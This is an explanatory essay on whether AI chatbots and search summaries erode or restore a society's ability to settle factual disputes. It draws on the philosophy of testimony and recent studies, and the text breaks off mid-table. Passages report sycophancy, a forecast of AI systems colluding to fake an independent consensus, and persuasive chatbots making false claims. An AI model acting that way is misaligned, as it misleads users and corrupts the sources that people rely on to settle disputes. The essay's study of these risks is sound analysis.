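# Do AI Intermediaries Erode a Society's Ability to Resolve Factual Disagreement?

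## How societies settle factual disputes through trust in others

An AI intermediary is an AI system that selects, summarises or judges other people's claims before they reach a reader. Examples include chatbots that answer questions about the news, programs that write summaries above search results, and systems that rule on whether disputed posts are true. Millions of people now use such systems to find out about the world. Some researchers expect this to erode a society's ability to settle factual disputes, others expect AI to restore common ground that societies had already lost, and still others expect little change.

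People settle factual disputes mostly by relying on others. Few of the people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have read the studies, and fewer still could tell a good study from a bad one. They learned this from doctors, reporters and health agencies, who learned it from researchers. Philosophers have paid close attention to this reliance only in the last few decades, though the central debate about it goes back to the eighteenth century.

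### Testimony

In philosophy, "testimony" means someone telling others that something is so, taken as a reason to believe it. It includes a friend's report of a football score, a textbook and a weather bulletin, as well as what a witness says in court. The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought no kind of reasoning was more common or more necessary to human life than reasoning from testimony. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that nearly everyone in the modern debate agrees with Hume that people learn from it. They disagree about when a hearer is entitled to believe what someone says.

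Hume held that a hearer needs independent evidence that the speaker is reliable, meaning evidence that does not itself come from what other people have told her. She has such evidence if, for example, a friend has told her about a new puppy three times over the years and each time she visited and saw the puppy. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, held instead that trust is the justified default, so a hearer may believe what people tell her unless she has reason to doubt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* explains that Reid argued that honesty in speakers and credulity in hearers are as much a part of human nature as eyesight. People believe there is a table in the room when they see one, without first demanding proof that their eyesight is reliable.

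The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* collects the main objections to the view that a hearer needs evidence of reliability before she may believe what she is told. On Hume's version, she must first establish that testimony is generally reliable. She would have to confirm an enormous number of reports in person, about medicine, history and much else, and nobody has the time. If she instead checks Alice's word against Bill's, and Bill's against Carly's, she will eventually need Alice to vouch for Carly. Some of Hume's followers ask only for evidence that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. That avoids the circularity, but three-year-olds lack even this much evidence about their parents, and it seems odd to conclude that they have no right to believe them. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel is in a similar position.

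The standard objection to Reid is that his view permits gullibility. It would entitle a reader who finds an anonymous blog, and knows nothing for or against its writer, to believe everything on it. Philosophers have not settled whether trust needs positive reasons, but Elizabeth Fricker has proposed a compromise in which adults need them and small children do not.

### Epistemic dependence

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig described the position of someone who believes an expert. The hearer, B, has good reasons to believe that the expert, A, has good reasons to believe a claim. A has done the research, while B only has grounds for thinking that A did it and is competent. B's grounds add nothing to the case for the claim itself. A chain of people relying on each other in this way, however long, must end with someone who has the evidence.

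Epistemic dependence means having good reason to believe something only because other people hold evidence that one cannot check oneself. Hardwig thought such a belief could be fully rational even if the person holding it could never do the research, could not assess it, and perhaps could not understand it. He found the alternative absurd, because the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would become, since each of them could check a smaller share of it. He concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A patient who reads up on her illness and overrules her cardiologist has usually replaced a better-informed judgement with a worse one. Hardwig did allow that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer when she has grounds to think that the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more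 to her than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument and so rely less on the expert's integrity.

Scientists also depend on one another within a single experiment, as Hardwig's best-known example shows. In 1983 a team of 99 physicists submitted a short paper on how often a beam of light produces "charmed" particles, which exist only for an instant. One of them, William Bugg, described the work to Hardwig. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The team split into five groups by region to go through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 events, and ended with 47 of the kind they wanted. One group, which handled about a third of the data, put in 60 person-years.

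Many of the paper's 99 authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require, while most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig offered two answers to the question of who knew the result and left the reader to choose. Either a person can know something without possessing the evidence for it, or the team as a whole knows it and no single member does.

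Relying on others for facts works because of safeguards, which in research include training, peer review and the threat of a ruined career for anyone caught inventing data. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a person who deserves belief on the witness stand, under threat of a perjury charge, but may not deserve it on the same question in private conversation. A society's trust structure is the set of people, institutions and rules that its members jointly rely on to establish facts. It can fail because its sources stop deserving trust or because people stop trusting sources that still deserve it.

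### When two experts disagree

Deferring to experts is easy when they agree. Hardwig granted that when they disagree, the layperson may have to suspend judgement or pick a side on no rational basis. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), thought that she could often do better. He also noted that the old debate over testimony hardly matters here. Reid's default entitles her to believe each expert, but she cannot believe both, so she must choose using something she learns about them. Goldman identified five kinds of evidence she might use: the arguments the experts give, agreement by other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

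Experts' arguments give an outsider limited help, because much of what experts say is "esoteric", Goldman's word for statements whose truth an outsider cannot judge. She can still judge how the experts respond to each other. If one rebuts every point and the other never manages to answer, that is some sign that the first has greater expertise, but it can mislead, since debaters and well-coached witnesses can fake it. She can use this sign only if she sees the two experts answer each other.

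Agreement by other experts looks more solid, and Goldman's treatment of it is the most original part of the paper. Let H be the disputed claim. When a listener learns that expert X believes H, the amount by which she should raise her confidence depends on a ratio, the probability that X would believe H if it were true divided by the probability that X would believe it if it were false. When she then learns that Y believes H too, she multiplies by a second ratio:

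P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence for H. The same holds if Y copies X 80 per cent of the time, whether X is right or wrong. But if Y would agree with X 90 per cent of the time when X is right and 30 per cent of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement triples the odds in favour of H. So a thousand followers of one guru provide no more evidence than the guru alone, and a few people who reached their view separately can outweigh them. The important property is independence, the extent to which one source would not repeat another's mistake.

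In Goldman's account, credentials are also a form of agreement, because a university that grants a degree is vouching for the candidate's grasp of what the field accepts. Credentials therefore share the weaknesses of agreement, and if a whole discipline is biased, its degrees will reflect that bias. Evidence about interests is often the easiest to get. Goldman cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

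An expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust her. Goldman argues that laypeople can use this evidence even if they could not have judged her answers when she gave them, because many questions become easy with time. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things shows her expertise to people who have no idea how she does it, and she can then vouch for others. However, laypeople may not have access to track records. A juror listening to two rival witnesses, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look into their past predictions.

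How far this answers Hardwig is debatable. He thought a layperson's questions would expose only the more obvious quacks, and some later philosophers have argued that using Goldman's criteria well takes the expertise a layperson lacks. Goldman himself called his conclusion mixed. His list is still a convenient inventory of what a layperson has to go on, and we can ask how much of it she can still use when a new source of information appears.

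### Three senses of "resolved"

People mean different things when they call a factual dispute resolved. *Skeptical Arguments and Deep Disagreement* uses the most common definition, which is that the parties come to have the same attitude to the claim. "Resolved" can also mean that the sides accept a procedure's verdict, whatever they privately think, or that the verdict is correct.

People can accept a verdict, agree on an answer, or have the correct answer, and one often happens without the others. A candidate who loses a recount may concede even though she believes for the rest of her life that the officials miscounted, so the verdict is accepted without agreement. Everyone in a village may believe the same false rumour, in which case they agree but are wrong. An astronomer can be right about an eclipse while half the town laughs at her, so her correct answer hasn't settled the dispute.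 People can even come to agree without reaching an answer. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, discusses the philosopher Richard Feldman's distinction between resolving a disagreement and resolving the issue. If both sides decide that the evidence is too thin and suspend judgement, they no longer disagree, but the issue remains open.

For most public purposes, it is enough that people accept a verdict, even if some still disagree with it. Courts, election boards and statistical offices exist partly because society can't wait for everyone to agree. But people will not, and should not, keep accepting a procedure that is often wrong, so correctness matters in the long run even to those who only want peace. If people's opinions move closer together in an experiment, that shows greater agreement, but it doesn't by itself show whether they moved towards the truth.

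### Deep disagreement

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), the philosopher Robert Fogelin also argued that ordinary argument depends on accepted procedures. He called an exchange "normal" when the participants share a background of beliefs and preferences, along with procedures for settling differences. If two baseball fans disagree about which of two players hit more triples last year, for example, they look it up, and if the record book does not convince one of them, there is no point in talking to him. People can show that the book contains errors, but nobody asks why anyone should trust record books at all. Even insults depend on this shared background, since calling someone pig-headed means accusing him of resisting reasons whose force he would admit in any other context.

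In a deep disagreement, that background is missing. The two sides differ over what Fogelin, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, treated as framework propositions, the commitments that determine what counts as a reason. Wittgenstein imagined people who consult an oracle where others would consult a physicist. They can be given reasons to prefer physics, but only someone who already believes in physics would find those reasons convincing. Fogelin concluded that no rational procedure can resolve such cases, which leaves only persuasion.

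His main examples, abortion and racial quotas, are moral disputes in which the sides might accept all the same facts. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Wittgenstein and Deep Disagreement* describes a factual dispute between a young-earth creationist and a scientist. They begin by disagreeing about the age of the Earth, but soon find that they also disagree about whether carbon dating works and whether scientific institutions deserve trust. Any evidence the scientist produces comes from a source the creationist has already ruled out.

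Feldman thought Fogelin too pessimistic. He argued that if neither side can give any reason to prefer its framework, both should suspend judgement, and that doing so rationally resolves the disagreement. Henderson replies that this is resolution only in a weak sense, because two people who suspend judgement still lack the common ground Fogelin was asking about and will be no better able to settle the next question. Henderson's objection seems right, at least for a society that has to act on the answer, since it cannot, for example, have its health department suspend judgement about a vaccine indefinitely.

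Fogelin warned against exaggerating how common deep disagreements are. He noted that a furious quarrel can be shallow, and that someone with wild beliefs about the end of the world may still be a good authority on other subjects, such as short-term leases. But the line between deep and shallow disagreements may shift. Fogelin could dismiss as bizarre a person who distrusts baseball records in general. People who distrust official figures on crime or unemployment in general are more familiar, and as they become more numerous, disputes that those figures used to settle will start to resemble the one about the oracle.

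### Where the AI intermediary comes in

Goldman ended his 2001 paper by asking what kinds of "communicational intermediaries" might help laypeople trust experts for good reasons instead of blindly. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) write that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now curate the information people receive and often replace traditional search. They cite Hardwig to explain why this matters. People must depend on others for most of what they know, so they will increasingly depend on the intermediaries that convey that knowledge.

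Search engines and newspapers are intermediaries too. A traditional search engine's ranking has a large effect on what people read, but the engine lists pages with their publishers' names and leaves the user to read and weigh them. An AI intermediary does much of that reading and weighing itself and returns a single text in its own words. Many search engines now do both, and their summaries at the top of the page count as AI intermediaries. A newspaper is more like an AI intermediary, since its staff select, summarise and judge. But it has an editor, reporters who sign their work, and an edition that thousands of people read in the same form, whereas a chatbot composes its answer for one person, in reply to that person's wording.

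An AI intermediary passes on claims that other people have made, and it can affect a society's disputes even if everything it passes on is true. This distinguishes it from the use of AI to fabricate photographs, voices or news stories, which puts false evidence into circulation. It is contested whether an intermediary's answers count as testimony, because most definitions require a testifier to intend to communicate something, as Bell (2026) points out in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*. Users face a practical difficulty either way. Bell observes that laypeople now have to choose between competing AI systems much as Goldman's layperson had to choose between experts.

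### Two neighbours and a crime rate

Suppose that Ruth thinks crime in her city rose last year and her neighbour Owen thinks it fell. Both read the local newspaper, which reports that the police department's annual figures show a slight fall in recorded offences. The article also quotes a criminologist who warns that many victims of car break-ins no longer call the police. Ruth cites this warning, and Owen replies that a household survey, which does not rely on police records, also shows a fall. They may never agree about how safe the city is, but they are arguing about the same article and the same table of figures, and the table can settle questions for them roughly as the record book does for baseball fans. If Ruth accepts that recorded crime fell but still suspects that the real total rose, they have settled part of the dispute and know what remains.

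Now suppose Ruth and Owen have no newspaper, and each asks a chatbot on their own phone. Ruth asks why crime is getting worse and gets a fluent paragraph about a rise in car theft. Owen asks whether crime has come down and gets an equally fluent one about the fall in total offences. Both paragraphs could be accurate, but neither neighbour has seen the other's. In terms of Goldman's list, each is left with the following.

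| Kind of evidence | Newspaper and official statistics | A private chatbot each |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One article, with a critic's objection in it, which both have read | Plenty, and more on request, but each neighbour has read a different set |
| Agreement by other experts | The criminologist and a survey that does not use police records | A second chatbot may concur, but neither neighbour can tell whether it drew on the same sources |
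| Credentials | A named reporter, a named academic, a public office with published methods | The AI company's reputation, plus the credentials of any sources that the answer names |
| Interests | Local people know the owner's politics and the police chief's wish for good figures | The company's commercial interests are no secret; their bearing on this answer is hard to see |
| Track record | Years of back issues, corrections and revised figures, open to anyone | Each neighbour's own experience, mostly with other topics, and any published tests of the system |

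The chatbot gives Ruth a good deal of useful evidence. She can ask it what "recorded offences" means, demand the best case against her own view, and keep asking until she understands, which is more than most people could ask of a criminologist. It is weaker on track record, which Goldman rated as the best evidence, and on the kind of argument he thought a layperson could use, in which two experts answer each other. Ruth and Owen each see only a single source responding to their own questions.

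Some of the loss is recoverable if the answers name their sources. The neighbours can then compare answers and follow the links to the police department's table. If they take the trouble to do so, and both still accept the table, their dispute is again an ordinary one with an agreed place to look things up.

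## The case that AI intermediaries erode this ability

Those who expect erosion doubt that many people will take that trouble. They also doubt that the sources behind the links will stay as good as they were. No single author makes the whole argument, but its parts fit together like this:

1. To settle factual disputes, people need sources that both sides can see, check and hold responsible for mistakes.
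2. AI intermediaries move inquiry into private conversations and hide the sources.
3. People who get their answers this way lose the habit and skill of checking.
4. What AI systems write feeds back into the material that people and AI systems draw on.
5. So disputes become harder to end, and errors harder to correct.

The first two premises describe Ruth and Owen each using a chatbot, and the next two explain why checking the facts themselves might not settle their disagreement. Ruth could look up the police figures herself, unless years of ready answers have left her unable or unwilling to. Looking them up would also help her less if most of the pages she found were written by AI systems copying one another.

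Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, give the broadest recent statement of the position. The paper's thirty authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and also Thomas Costello, whose earlier experiments found that talking with a chatbot can weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. By "epistemic risks" they mean threats to people's shared ability to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep their sources of information healthy. They describe three mechanisms:

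- **Persuasion and manipulation.** People can use AI deliberately to manipulate others for political or economic ends. AI can also do harm that nobody intended, for instance through sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear.
- **Cognitive offloading.** People hand mental work to AI in a way that the authors think differs in kind from their use of earlier technologies, and their own thinking may decline.
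- **Feedback loops.** People and AI systems learn from each other's output, and AI systems from other AI systems, which narrows the range of ideas that all of them draw on.

Yang and colleagues expect these mechanisms to amplify one another. Someone who has stopped checking claims is presumably easier to persuade, for example, and what she then posts online becomes material for the next system. They also think AI could improve people's reasoning to an unprecedented degree, though not by default. Offloading and feedback loops correspond to premises 3 and 4. Persuasion has no premise of its own because it can either prolong a disagreement or end it. A chatbot that persuades both neighbours of the same claim has ended their dispute, even if the claim is false.

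### Sources that both sides can check

Taken literally, premise 1 is too strong, because people accept many verdicts they could never check, as most of Hardwig's 99 physicists did with parts of their own paper. A voter can accept a recount without counting any ballots because she knows her party had an observer in the room who would have complained about a miscount. So the premise needs only that someone on each side can check, and that the others know it.

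Moldoveanu and Baum (2026), in *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, similarly describe public claims as resting on chains of testimony, inference, institutional certification, and unstated trust. People along the chain often have something to gain by distorting a claim or omitting part of it, and they can get away with it more easily when nobody can audit the chain.

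Not every kind of resolution requires shared, checkable sources. If everyone in a town asked the same chatbot and believed it, they would agree without anyone seeing a source. These sources matter when people who still disagree need a reason to accept a verdict, and when the verdict has to be correct.

### Private answers

Bailey (2025) argues in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility* that debate is shifting from public venues to private chats, and that this will probably weaken the collective correction of errors. If a newspaper prints the wrong number of burglaries, thousands of people read it, and one who knows the right number, such as a police employee, may notice the mistake and prompt a correction that the same readers can find. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong number, only that person sees it, and someone who had to ask is unlikely to notice the mistake.

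AI answers also make the sources harder to see. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, trace this to the change from ranking documents to composing a single answer, which tends to hide the differences between sources. Many chatbots do link to their sources, so premise 2 holds only if people mostly ignore the links and use AI in place of other sources.

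The evidence is mixed. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, randomly assigned 96 students to look things up with a chatbot, ordinary web search or both, told them all to verify what they found, and recorded where they looked on the screen. Students with only the chatbot finished fastest and trusted their tool most, but they paid less attention to evidence about sources and made fewer attempts to cross-check. Part of that difference comes from the design, since these students had fewer places to check. Students with both tools spent the largest share of their viewing time on source evidence (27.9 per cent) and did best on a second, similar task. This suggests that AI need not displace checking, at least when people are told to check.

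Outside the laboratory, people who take up AI seem to combine it with search. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, found in browsing data that users of language models later visited a wider range of websites and increasingly used the models together with search. This counts against the idea that AI users stop seeing sources altogether. But the same data show attention spreading from a few dominant sites to many smaller ones, which is less reassuring for premise 1. Ruth and Owen may each read more widely than before but have fewer pages in common.

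### The habit and skill of checking

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, giving readers "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". They worry less about wrong answers than about answers that make evaluation seem optional. They also hold that language models do not track truth at all. Marchal and colleagues argue instead that a system can give justified answers without understanding truth, so long as it tracks truth reliably. The claim about readers doesn't depend on who is right, because a reader can accept a correct answer without evaluating it as easily as a wrong one.

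People have long practised cognitive offloading, such as leaving arithmetic to calculators and routes to satellite navigation. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) points out that earlier tools often led people to reorganise and specialise their mental work without any general decline. The paper says AI may be different because it merges searching, filtering and synthesis in a single interface. For premise 3 to hold, using AI must cause people to check claims less often or less well, the effect must last, and it must reach the people whose checking others rely on.

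Surveys cannot establish whether AI use weakens critical thinking. A much-cited study by Gerlich (2025) found that frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking, but this may be because weaker critical thinkers use AI more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the study measured everyone at one point in time and relied on people's own reports of their AI use.

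Experiments are more informative. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three of them with 1,222 people in the United States. Some participants worked through a set of problems with a chatbot that had the answers ready, and the rest worked without AI. The researchers then took the chatbot away without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers took skipping a problem as a sign that someone had given up. On those last three problems, the groups did as follows:

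| Task | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second row is a better guide than the first. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed weak participants who worked alone but kept weak participants who got their answers from the chatbot, so it probably exaggerated the gap. When they instead screened people beforehand with an unassisted test, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

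How people used the chatbot also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked it for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiments did not measure lasting effects. The people without AI had also just had more practice, so any advantage they had may reflect that practice rather than a loss of skill among AI users.

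In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) review the wider evidence and distinguish skills, which people acquire through practice, from basic abilities such as attention and working memory. They expect skills to suffer when people offload them entirely, but think basic abilities may be more resilient. Checking a source is a skill, so on this account it is at risk. The review describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high school students practised mathematics with or without AI, then worked without it. Students whose AI would solve the problems for them later did worse than those who had never had AI. Students whose AI tutor probed their understanding and withheld the answers did no worse than those who had never had AI.

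Their other example is a study of experienced endoscopists. Before an AI detection tool arrived, they found adenomas, a kind of growth in the bowel, in about 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months after its arrival, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it. Something else may have changed between the two periods, but the drop is a warning that skilled people may lose some of their skill quickly.

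People may also learn less deeply from AI. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) found in seven experiments with 10,462 participants that people who learned about a topic from an AI summary tended to develop shallower knowledge than people who used web search, even when the core facts were the same. Participants also wrote advice based on what they had learned, and 1,501 evaluators who did not know where the advice came from rated the AI users' advice as less informative and less trustworthy (infoDOCKET, *AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search*, 2025). This matters for other people too, since most of us learn a good deal from friends who have looked something up.

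*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to premise 3. Over four weeks, 67 people attended three sessions in which they judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each session they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to talk them out of any mistakes, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they used it. But on the new items, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

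The larger drop looks like a loss of skill, but tiredness could explain part of it. Accuracy on the items that participants judged at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting change, and it fell by 6.8 points, a difference small enough to be chance. The study also had no comparison group, since everyone used the chatbot. It is good evidence that being corrected by a chatbot does not teach people to spot fakes, but much weaker evidence that people lose an ability they already had.

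Some evidence points the other way. *The calculator analogy* reports that four meta-analyses from 2025 found mostly positive effects of language models in education, including moderate gains in higher-order reasoning and learner autonomy, though no long-term studies exist yet. Together with the results on hints and tutoring, these findings suggest that the damage comes from taking finished answers, not from using AI as such. This is only partly comforting, because most people who ask a chatbot about the news want a finished answer.

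### Reliable answers that nobody understands

The average person's checking may matter less than the experiments imply. Before chatbots, most people checked little, and they got by because reporters, researchers and a few persistent readers checked for them. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) makes an argument that applies to these specialists and does not depend on AI making mistakes.

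Hila distinguishes two kinds of justification for a belief. A person has reflective justification if she understands the grounds for the belief, and reliabilist justification if it comes from a source that is usually right, whether or not she understands why. A society needs both, because reliable sources spread knowledge but only people who understand the reasons produce it. Hila argues that language models reliably transmit information whose grounds people worked out earlier. As the models become more reliable, people have less reason to understand those grounds, and society's reflective knowledge shrinks even while the answers stay correct.

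AI systems now produce findings of their own, so the claim that models only pass on what people have already established is out of date, but the worry about their users remains. Hardwig would reply that it is rational to believe a reliable source without understanding its reasons, and that textbooks have always encouraged this. Hila can accept much of this reply, since the theory asks people to apply reflective standards only within their own fields. Outside those fields, they need only keep assessing whether their sources are reliable. The danger is greatest if specialists stop understanding their own subjects, because Hardwig's chain of people relying on one another would then no longer end with someone who has the evidence. The endoscopists are a small example of how that could begin, but nobody has yet shown it happening in the professions that check public facts.

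### AI output as source material

Even a skilled and willing checker needs reliable sources to check claims against. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 per cent of newly published articles in the US press. They describe how errors could circulate as AI systems read and write more of what is online. For example, an AI system preparing a stock market report could pick up a made-up social media story about a company's impending collapse and report it as news. Other systems could then read the report and spread it further, and systems that can trade might even make the story look true by selling the shares.

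AI systems might also collude and create a false consensus by posting content that seems to come from independent sources. Readers who believed the sources were independent would become more confident without good reason, like someone who counts each follower of Goldman's guru as separate evidence. Marchal and colleagues fear that this could lead to a "verification crisis", in which the usual ways of checking a claim, such as asking who published it, stop working or become easy to game. As the material outgrows what people can verify, they would depend on AI to sort it, the same kind of system that helped cause the problem.

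These are forecasts about future systems more than measurements of present ones. For premise 4 to hold, AI-written text must make up a large share of what people and AI systems consult, and the systems must fail to recognise and discount it. Newspapers copied each other's mistakes before chatbots existed, and provenance, a traceable record of where a claim came from and who vouches for it, usually ended the copying. Anyone can check a rumour about burglaries against the police department's table as long as the department keeps publishing it. The premise is more worrying for questions that have no such record, or whose record is kept by institutions that can no longer afford to maintain it.

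### The same answer for everyone, or a different one for each?

Critics of AI intermediaries often voice two fears that seem to contradict each other. Marchal and colleagues warn of homogenisation, in which most people rely on systems with overlapping training data and come to frame questions and weigh evidence in the same way. They also warn of "epistemic silos", in which a personalised system shows each user only what suits her. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists both belief homogenisation and belief reinforcement. Bailey worries that a single synthesised answer will hide disagreement, and also that people will look for a model whose answers match their views.

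Disputes become harder to end if chatbots give people different answers. If chatbots give everyone the same answer, disputes may well end sooner, but a mistake in that answer will last longer because fewer people have reason to question it. An advocate of the erosion argument therefore cannot attribute both harms to the same effect on the same claim.

Both effects can still occur, on different questions or in different parts of an answer. A chatbot may give everyone the same boiling point for water but adapt to the user on immigration, where the wording of a question often reveals the user's views. The effects may also occur at different times. Yang and colleagues think that feedback loops are already making ideas more uniform and could later fragment them.

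Both problems could arise in a single dispute. Suppose Ruth's and Owen's chatbots rely on the same police figures, and neither mentions that many victims of car break-ins no longer call the police. Ruth's answer emphasizes the rise in car theft, while Owen's emphasizes the fall in total offences. They still disagree about whether crime rose, and neither learns why the figures may be too low.

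## The case that AI intermediaries restore common ground

People who expect AI to restore common ground compare private chatbots with social media feeds. A chatbot looks like a loss compared with a newspaper that both neighbours read, but many people had given up such newspapers for feeds long before chatbots arrived. If Ruth's feed is full of robbery videos and Owen's is full of jokes about people who panic over crime, a chatbot that gives each of them an accurate paragraph based on the same police figures may bring their views closer together.

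The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media* (2026), classifies communication technologies by whether they make people's pictures of the world more or less alike. He calls the printing press "diverging". It spread Lutheran ideas across sixteenth-century Europe and let scholars compare texts and see where they contradicted each other. Social media is also diverging, since its algorithms give each user a different feed. Network television news was "converging". In the mid-1960s, 90 per cent of the American televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three network newscasts, and with so few competitors, none gained much by standing out.

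Matthews thinks chatbots resemble the networks. His example is from January 2026, when a federal immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good in her car. Elon Musk claimed on X that she had tried to run people over. When users asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's own company, whether she had, it answered no. Matthews says ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give similar answers. This is only one case, and he calls his theory provisional.

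### From shared training data to shared beliefs

Matthews's comparison depends on AI having few suppliers, and so far it does. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, reports that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and Google's Gemini more than a billion monthly users. He also cites a Pew survey in which 42 per cent of American adults said they used chatbots to search for information. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* points out that only the largest companies and states can afford the hardware for a leading model, whereas anyone can open a social media account.

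These suppliers also train their models on much the same text. Major newspapers and academic publishers make up a far larger share of that text than of the internet as a whole. The researchers who train the models come from a pool of a few thousand people who move between the same companies, and they teach the models to follow mainstream expert opinion. As a result, The Argument says, even a chatbot's mistakes tend to lean towards the mainstream. Matthews adds that a chatbot behaves basically the same way for everyone until a user supplies context.

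Optimists think customers give AI companies a reason to keep answers accurate. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) argues that a social media company loses nothing when a false story attracts attention, but a law firm will not pay for a model that garbles case law. It is also hard to change a model's political leanings without damaging the rest of it. In July 2025, Musk's company instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and the company withdrew many of the changes. Hanania (2026), a columnist who shares the optimists' view, doubts that partisan chatbots would sell, because most people choose products for their usefulness. He cites a conservative alternative to Amazon that even Republicans ignore.

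In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, the polarisation researchers Brady and Finkel expect advertising to undo this incentive. OpenAI began showing advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks they were earning money at a rate of more than $100 million a year. A company that sells advertising does better when users stay longer, and people like to stay where they are told they are right. Brady and Finkel don't expect anyone to decide to make chatbots more divisive, just as Facebook didn't decide to polarise America.

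Both sides describe real customers. The lawyer with a false citation finds out in court, and her firm cancels its subscription. If Owen is wrong about crime in his city, he may never find out, and the mistake will hardly affect him. So the commercial argument is more convincing for facts people use at work than for the political facts they quarrel over, unless companies cannot make a model that is careful about work and flattering about politics. According to Vox, making such a model would be difficult in practice.

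People must also believe the answers, and the philosopher Dan Williams makes the fullest case on this point. His March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* calls language models a "technocratising force" that returns influence to experts, as Roper (2026) reports in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*. In *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025), Williams argued that social media mattered mainly because it removed the gatekeepers of older media, and that it revealed popular beliefs more than it created them. If he is right, fixing social media's algorithms would not restore agreement, and something would have to make expert opinion more persuasive.

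Williams thinks chatbots can do this because they tailor their answers to each person's doubts. Someone who believes that vaccines cause autism has usually heard a particular argument for it, which a general statement from a health agency does not address. A chatbot can respond to that argument and then to the next one, for as long as the person likes. Hanania notes that committed conspiracy theorists often know more about their subject than the people trying to correct them, so a human fact-checker would have to spend weeks preparing. Vox adds that admitting a mistake to another person, especially in public, can feel like a loss of status, while admitting one to a chatbot does not. The privacy that Bailey blames for weakening public correction may therefore help individuals change their minds.

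### The Financial Times simulation

The best-known attempt to measure the effect is an analysis by John Burn-Murdoch in the Financial Times of 28 March 2026. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies its data as the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. According to James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch used language models in place of real users, gave half of these simulated users beliefs taken from the survey, and had them discuss political subjects with each of the main chatbots. He then estimated each user's final position by averaging the user's opening position and the chatbot's response, weighted 80 per cent to the user and 20 per cent to the chatbot.

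He placed ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on the centre-left and Grok on the centre-right, and concluded that chatbots nudge people away from extremes and towards more moderate positions, closer to those of experts. Social media, by contrast, over-represented the radical left and right.

Rosen-Birch objects that Burn-Murdoch had no basis for the 20 per cent figure. Burn-Murdoch cited a December 2025 study in *Science*, but that study used chatbots instructed to persuade people, unlike an ordinary chatbot answering a question. Nor did it find that people in general move a fifth of the way towards a chatbot's position. The study also complicates the optimists' case. Brewminate reports that the most persuasive chatbots offered the most facts, but that those giving the most information also made the most inaccurate claims.

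Some arithmetic shows how much the weighting matters. Suppose two users stand at 2 and 8 on a ten-point scale, 6 points apart. The formula moves them as follows:

| Chatbot's answers to the two users | Where the users end up | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to both | 2.6 and 7.4 | 4.8 |
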